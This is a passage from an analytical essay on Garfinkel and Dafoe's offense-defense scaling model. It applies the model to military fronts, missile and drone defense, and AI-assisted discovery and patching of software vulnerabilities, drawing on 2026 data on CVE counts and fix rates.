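In their example the threshold is 10 × 1 ÷ 2, or five units. Against a defender at this threshold, an attacker with fifty units does no better than one with five, because only one unit can fight at each point and the model has no second wave. The threshold is therefore a minimum density that holds regardless of the attacker's size, an idea Biddle and colleagues had rejected in 1991.

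The threshold is also a more general form of Mearsheimer's minimum. With his figures, it is again one brigade per 21 km, and it depends just as heavily on the force ratio an attacker is assumed to need. Garfinkel and Dafoe cited the longstanding 3:1 rule of thumb but used 2:1 in their charts. At 3:1, the threshold in their example would fall from five units to about 3.3.

The threshold is also proportional to M, so anything that stops an attacker from massing, as drones have in Ukraine, lowers the number of troops a defender needs. Garfinkel and Dafoe would count this as a change in the contest success function, which they distinguished from growth in the two sides' investments.

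In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the front is secure once the defender's force is dense enough, which here takes five units. Security declines gradually below that threshold, without the sudden collapse that NATO's planners feared. A defender with 4.9 units lets through only 0.08 units of an equally large attacking force, and at most 0.2 units of a force of any size.

The 1991 model has the same rise and fall, but no density makes the defender safe against every attacker. The attacker sends fresh units forward as the first wave wears out, so a larger army can attack for longer. The defender has reserves and can adapt, so a thin front is less dangerous than Garfinkel and Dafoe's model implies. Garfinkel and Dafoe's defender has its whole army along the front and can choose only how to spread it, so it is more like the 1991 defender that could not deepen its positions.

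Leaving out reinforcements therefore affects the threshold more than the general pattern. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered relaxing each of their assumptions and reported that reasonable changes, including reinforcements and a more realistic rule for casualties, did not challenge the basic mechanism. They were more tentative about battles fought in several rounds, with reinforcements or repeated waves of attackers, where they expected the same pattern but had not explored the question in depth. The 1991 model, which includes both, somewhat supports that expectation but does not support a fixed minimum, so a government should not use NM/B to decide how many troops it can safely cut.

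### When the pattern should appear elsewhere

Garfinkel and Dafoe then described a more general contest, in which an attacker can strike through many separate routes and each side covers some of them. The points on a front are one example, and undiscovered flaws in software are another. They identified four conditions that together guarantee OD-scaling:

- Local defense superiority: an attack along any one route achieves almost nothing if the defender covers that route as fully as possible.
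- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender covers every route as fully as possible.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage than the defender on at least one route, and achieves something there.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves almost nothing if it fails on every route, and something significant if it succeeds on at least one.

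Under these conditions, the attacker's success must rise and then fall as both sides invest more. With no investment, the attacker achieves nothing. At some higher level, it finds a gap in the defense, and getting through on one route is enough for the attack to succeed. At a still higher level, the defender has covered every route, so the attacker again achieves almost nothing.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In the invasion example, the defender needs ten units to cover every point as fully as possible, yet five are enough to stop every attack. The conditions also don't show where the turning point is. Two countries could know that their contest meets all four conditions without knowing whether further growth would help the attacker or the defender.

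### Missiles and drone swarms

Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe considered a warship that relies on interceptor missiles, using a model from a textbook by Alan Washburn and Moshe Kress. The attacker fires A missiles and the ship fires D interceptors, divided evenly among them. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each missile that survives has a probability Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is

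E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Suppose the attacker fires ten missiles and the ship fires twenty interceptors, two at each missile. If P is 0.7, each missile has a 9 percent chance of surviving both interceptors. If Q is 0.8, the ship takes 0.72 hits on average. If both sides double their fire, to twenty missiles and forty interceptors, each missile still has a 9 percent chance of surviving, but the ship takes 1.44 hits on average. At a fixed ratio of interceptors to missiles, the average number of hits grows in proportion to the number of missiles.

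Garfinkel and Dafoe's printed formula for success-from-a-ratio in this case, Q × D × (1 − P)^R*, omits a factor of 1/R*. In the example above, R* is 2, so their formula gives twice the correct number of hits. The error does not affect their conclusion, because R* stays constant as the exchange grows.

As in the invasion model, the attacker gains because total numbers grow, not because each missile has a better chance of getting through. But here the total is clearly the right measure, because the ship does not get larger or tougher when both sides fire more missiles.

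Growth in missile numbers would start to help the defender only if the ship could fill the air around it with enough interceptors to block every path. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that it could, because so many interceptors would interfere with and destroy one another. A ship can also carry only a limited number. They concluded that this growth probably favors the attacker at every scale.

Garfinkel and Dafoe left the case of drone swarms undecided. The attacker sends many drones to get close enough to a target to damage it, and the defender sends its own swarm to stop them. This resembles missile defense, but a defending drone can hover in place, coordinate closely with others and take on several attackers in turn. These abilities make it more plausible that a defender could fill the space around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected larger swarms to help attackers at first and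 thought still larger ones might eventually help defenders.

Garfinkel and Dafoe had little evidence about drone swarms in 2019, when the only military swarms they knew to be in development were not designed to carry weapons. They also did not know whether defenders would rely mainly on other drones. If guns or weapons that cover a whole area turn out to matter more, comparing one swarm with another would be less relevant. The drones over Ukraine are piloted individually, so they are not evidence of whether a coordinated swarm can saturate a defended space.

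## The same model applied to software vulnerabilities and AI

A zero day is a software vulnerability that an attacker knows about and the software's developers and users do not. Garfinkel and Dafoe applied their model of a land front to the search for zero days. The vulnerabilities in a piece of software take the place of points on the front, and each side covers a point by finding that vulnerability. The attacker is anyone looking for vulnerabilities to exploit, and the defender is everyone with an interest in fixing them, taken together. If both sides find the same vulnerability, it doesn't count as a zero day.

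The software has N vulnerabilities, and one unit of effort finds one of them on average. If the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, the expected number of zero days is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that no new flaws appear during the contest, and that each side's discoveries grow in proportion to its effort until it has found every flaw. The table shows the result for ten flaws and equal effort.

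| Effort on each side | Share of flaws the defender misses | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

The ratio-for-success follows the same curve. To expect one zero day, the attacker needs 1.25 units of effort if the defender invests 2 units, 2 if the defender invests 5, and 5 if the defender invests 8. The ratio of defender to attacker effort therefore rises from 1.6 to 2.5, then falls back to 1.6.

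The danger can last longer than an average suggests. If each side finds exactly one flaw per unit of effort, the attacker has a 98 percent chance of holding at least one zero day when both spend 8 units, and a 90 percent chance when both spend 9. Against an attacker who needs only one flaw, the defender gains little until it has found nearly all the flaws. But many attackers need more than one. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that a single serious bug is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, because attackers have to get through several layers of protection.

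### AI as more effort on both sides

Garfinkel and Dafoe measured effort by how many flaws it can find, so a better search tool counts as more investment by everyone who uses it. They inferred from the curve that automated discovery should help attackers up to some point and defenders after it. They thought defense would have a decisive advantage in the long run if tools let defenders find the large majority of flaws in their systems faster than new ones appear.

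They also argued that attackers might not gain even at first, because highly optimized tools may lead attackers and defenders to the same flaws more often than people searching in their own ways would. Each flaw that both sides find leaves the attacker with one fewer zero day, so they judged the short-term effect ambiguous.

Attackers and defenders may also get the tools at different times. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners so that defenders could use it first. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI and vulnerability research, found that a model of similar ability that anyone could download followed four months later.

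In the example with ten flaws, suppose both sides start at 2. If only the defender moves to 5, expected zero days fall from 1.6 to 1.0, but they rise to 2.5 once the attacker catches up. If the defender reaches 8 before the attacker moves, expected zero days fall to 0.4 and return only to 1.6 once the attacker also reaches 8. A head start therefore has a lasting benefit if it takes the defender past the middle of the curve.

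There is some evidence that defenders have used AI to find vulnerabilities in their own software. Lbath and colleagues counted CVE records, the public identifiers for disclosed vulnerabilities. In 2026 the number of records that vendors and projects issued for their own software rose 2.8-fold, compared with 1.6-fold for records from third parties. They concluded that the owners of code had gained the most from AI vulnerability discovery so far.

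### What a rediscovery rate can measure

Nobody knows N for real software, so we can't read its position on the curve directly. The rediscovery rate, the share of one party's finds that another party also finds independently, is an indirect measure. If discoveries are independent, the defender finds a fraction D/N of the flaws the attacker finds. At equal effort, the turning point is at D = N/2, where the rediscovery rate is 50 percent. This threshold is the same for any fixed ratio of effort up to two to one in the attacker's favor.

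Older estimates of how often different parties find the same flaw were far below 50 percent. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005), Eric Rescorla argued that attackers are unlikely to have found the flaws that defenders find. If so, defenders' searches would do little to reduce the supply of zero days, and growth in investment on both sides would strongly favor attackers. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) estimated that other parties rediscover about 5.7 percent of privately held zero days each year. At that rate, others would take about 12 years to find half of a fixed stock. Garfinkel and Dafoe accepted Rescorla's conclusion for low levels of effort and disputed it only for high ones.

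AI has made duplicates far more common, at least among people who report flaws. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reports that in May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, complained of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". The people who sent the reports wrote to a private list and could not see one another's messages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*. The duplicates therefore look like independent discoveries.

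These complaints still don't give a rediscovery rate. Torvalds did not say what share of flaws had more than one finder, and he was describing overlap among people who report flaws, whereas the model uses the overlap between those people and attackers. Lbath and colleagues described a closer case from October 2026, in which three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attempts to exploit it began before the agreed date for publishing the flaw.

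Even a measured rediscovery rate above 50 percent might not mean defenders had passed the turning point. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, and both sides use the same AI model, which finds the same 50. The rate is 100 percent and the attacker has no zero days, but 950 flaws remain for anyone with a different tool to find. Flaws also vary in difficulty, so two searchers tend to overlap on the easy ones whatever tools they use.

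*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested how much AI models overlap in the vulnerabilities they find, using real ones that AI systems had already found. All the models found the same 21, and none found 11 others. A fixed number of attempts found more vulnerabilities when spread across different models than when repeated with one, because the models missed partly different vulnerabilities. The benchmark supplied the files containing the flaws, which made the search easier than it is in practice. The results support Garfinkel and Dafoe's caveat about similar tools, but they also mean that a high rediscovery rate can overstate how much of the software anyone has covered.

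### Are the flaws running out?

N is rarely known, but a competition provides one case where it is. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a test on 40 flaws from the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. FuzzingBrain found 36 of the 40, including nine of the 12 that most teams had missed, and the general-purpose coding agent Claude Code found 26. If a defender used FuzzingBrain, an attacker used Claude Code, and their finds were independent, the attacker would expect 26 × 4 ÷ 40, or 2.6 zero days. The defender's coverage of 90 percent is well past the turning point. But the organizers had planted flaws for the contest, and finding those is weak evidence of an ability to find flaws that have survived years of inspection.

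Mozilla fixed many more security flaws in Firefox after searching it with a stronger model. Over two weeks in early 2026, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports produced with its model Claude Opus 4.6. These led Mozilla to fix 22 security flaws, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). Mozilla then searched with Claude Mythos Preview and fixed 271 more in a single release. It rated 180 of these high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Counting all sources, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025.

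Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, took this as a sign that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all" (The Next Web, *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*). Mozilla also argued, in a post quoted by LWN (2026), that attackers benefit when people can find flaws that machines can't, because an attacker can spend months of costly labor on one bug. That benefit disappears when finding bugs is cheap for everyone.

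The later search doesn't yet support this saturation argument. It found 12 times as many flaws as the earlier search, whereas a nearly exhausted stock of flaws should have yielded fewer. But the comparison is a poor test, because by then Mozilla had a better model and had built its own system for running searches. Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that they had not found all the latent bugs.

The file-transfer program curl has also been searched repeatedly for vulnerabilities, with mixed results. In June 2026 an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on its code and found 22 issues. The project had confirmed one as a vulnerability when its lead developer described the work (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*). In November a scanning service from Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities. The maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity, and classed 36 as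 ordinary bugs, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*.

Curl's maintainers had also raised their standard for calling a bug a vulnerability, so the low yield may not mean that curl is running short of serious flaws. Between those two searches, Anthropic's scanner had found a flaw that the maintainers rated high in severity, the first in curl since 2023. That release fixed 22 vulnerabilities, compared with nine in the one before (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). The project had refused reports throughout July, so some of the 22 may have been a backlog. In October Stenberg still saw no end to the reports.

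Software as a whole shows no sign of running out of vulnerabilities to find. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 a year earlier. Where they could date the code, people were reporting severe bugs at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Only 2.4 to 2.8 percent of the 2026 records named an AI system as the finder, but most records name no tool, so AI's share of the increase is unknown. Vulnerabilities could still become scarcer in principle. An earlier study found that discoveries in the operating system OpenBSD declined after years of audits, while Rescorla found no clear decline in other mature software.

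### When finding a flaw doesn't fix it

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. An extension that is not in their paper drops this assumption. Let q be the share of the defender's finds that are fixed on users' systems before an attacker can use them. While neither side has found everything, the number of usable flaws among the attacker's finds is

usable flaws = A × (1 − qD/N)

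At equal effort this number peaks at D = N/(2q). If q is 1, the peak is at N/2, as before. If q is one half or less, the peak lies at or beyond N, so growth helps the attacker until both sides have found every flaw. The defensive phase never arrives. With ten flaws, the results are:

| Effort on each side | q = 1 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
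| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The formula leaves out flaws that attackers learn about from the defender. Lbath and colleagues reported that AI models have produced working exploits within hours of a public fix. Slow updates therefore expose users to attackers who never found the flaw themselves.

The share of reports that lead to a fix puts a rough ceiling on q. Lbath and colleagues compiled these figures, in which Big Sleep is Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities and Patch the Planet is a program run by Trail of Bits:

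| Source of reports | Reported | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by an outside firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, sent directly to maintainers | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

Programs that sent small, selected batches had more than half of their reports fixed, while those that sent reports in bulk had far less than half fixed. The low shares are partly because some reports are recent and may still be fixed, and some will have been wrong. But a bulk program that predates AI discovery also got only 26 percent of its reports fixed within 90 days. Pesoli (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argues that checking reports, writing patches and shipping them have become the bottleneck, especially in open-source projects where the number of maintainers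 cannot grow as fast as the flow of reports.

A fix also has to reach users. Lbath and colleagues cited research showing that, in companies, a patch for client software can take more than six months to reach 90 percent of machines. They also cited Verizon's estimate that organizations had fully fixed only 26 percent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Stenberg described a large American power company that asked him for help updating an old copy of curl's library. He could not help because another application had installed it, and only that application's maker could replace it safely.

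So q probably varies widely between kinds of software. It may be well above one half for a vendor that searches its own code and updates users automatically, and well below for a volunteer project whose code is used in thousands of other products. AI can raise q as well as D. In 2026, Chrome took a median of 16 to 26 days to fix bugs whose reports named an AI as the finder, compared with 36 to 45 days for external reports generally. AI agents can also now write and check patches without human help. But across a sample of disclosures by many vendors, the median time from report to fix has stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016.

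Lbath and colleagues found no sign that attacks were coming sooner, as might be expected if attackers were already gaining from the growth in discovery. Among vulnerabilities that the US government listed as exploited within 90 days of disclosure, the median delay before listing was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. They could not tell whether defenders were keeping up or attackers had yet to use AI at scale. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) suggests another explanation, that attackers already had more vulnerabilities than they could exploit. In that case, a larger supply of zero days would not necessarily cause more attacks until AI also reduces the effort each attack takes.

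### New code

The 2019 model assumes a fixed stock of flaws, but developers keep adding code. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyzes attacks on AI systems, but its argument applies to any list of weaknesses. The defender will eventually close every weakness if the list is finite, each open weakness has at least some minimum chance of discovery in each round, and repairs work and last. With 100 weaknesses and a 10 percent chance per round, 77 rounds are enough to be 95 percent sure that all are closed. If the list keeps growing, the defender can still close each weakness eventually, but there may never be a moment when all are closed.

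The defender's position need not be hopeless even if new flaws keep appearing. Suppose 100 new flaws appear each year, and the defender fixes half of all those present. The stock settles at 200 before each year's fixes and 100 after them. The outcome then depends on how fast flaws are fixed compared with how fast they arrive. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models this as a queue in which AI speeds up attackers, discovery and patching, while new flaws arrive at a constant rate. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarizes 2025 work by Andrew Lohn, who doubted that the arrival rate would stay constant. He expected AI to lead to more products that need defending, and more complex ones, though he thought it might also help design safer software.

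There are few direct measurements of how fast new code adds flaws. curl's developers made 525 changes in the 70 days before one release, but that count doesn't measure how many flaws they added. Programming languages that prevent memory errors have clearly helped. In Google's Android, such errors fell from 76 percent of vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 percent in 2025. Mozilla planned to have AI check each change as developers submit it. Catching flaws before release would slow the rate at which new ones enter released software, which searching old code cannot do.

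### The objection that the balance rarely changes

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Maxwell Tabarrok doubts that new technology shifts the balance much. Part of his evidence is that death rates in war have shown no clear long-run trend despite centuries of enormous technical progress. One reason to expect this stability is that an attacker who invents a weapon must soon defend against copies of it. This reasoning seems to fit software well, since attackers and defenders can use the same AI model to search for flaws.

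*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* replies that deaths do not measure the balance. Easy conquest may cause more wars, but strong defenses can make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War, so the same death rate can occur under very different balances. This reply is persuasive if "balance" means the ease of attack. However, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that people also use the term for the extent of damage, and deaths are at least relevant to that.

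A flat trend would not refute Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. With ten flaws, the number of zero days attackers can expect rises from 1.6 when each side spends 2 to 2.5, then falls back to 1.6 when each spends 8. Someone who compared only the first and last figures would see no change. The reply to Tabarrok makes the related point that a temporary advantage can be enough for conquest, because a defeated society does not recover when the balance later swings back. Software usually offers more chances to recover than conquest does, but a patch cannot retrieve data already stolen.
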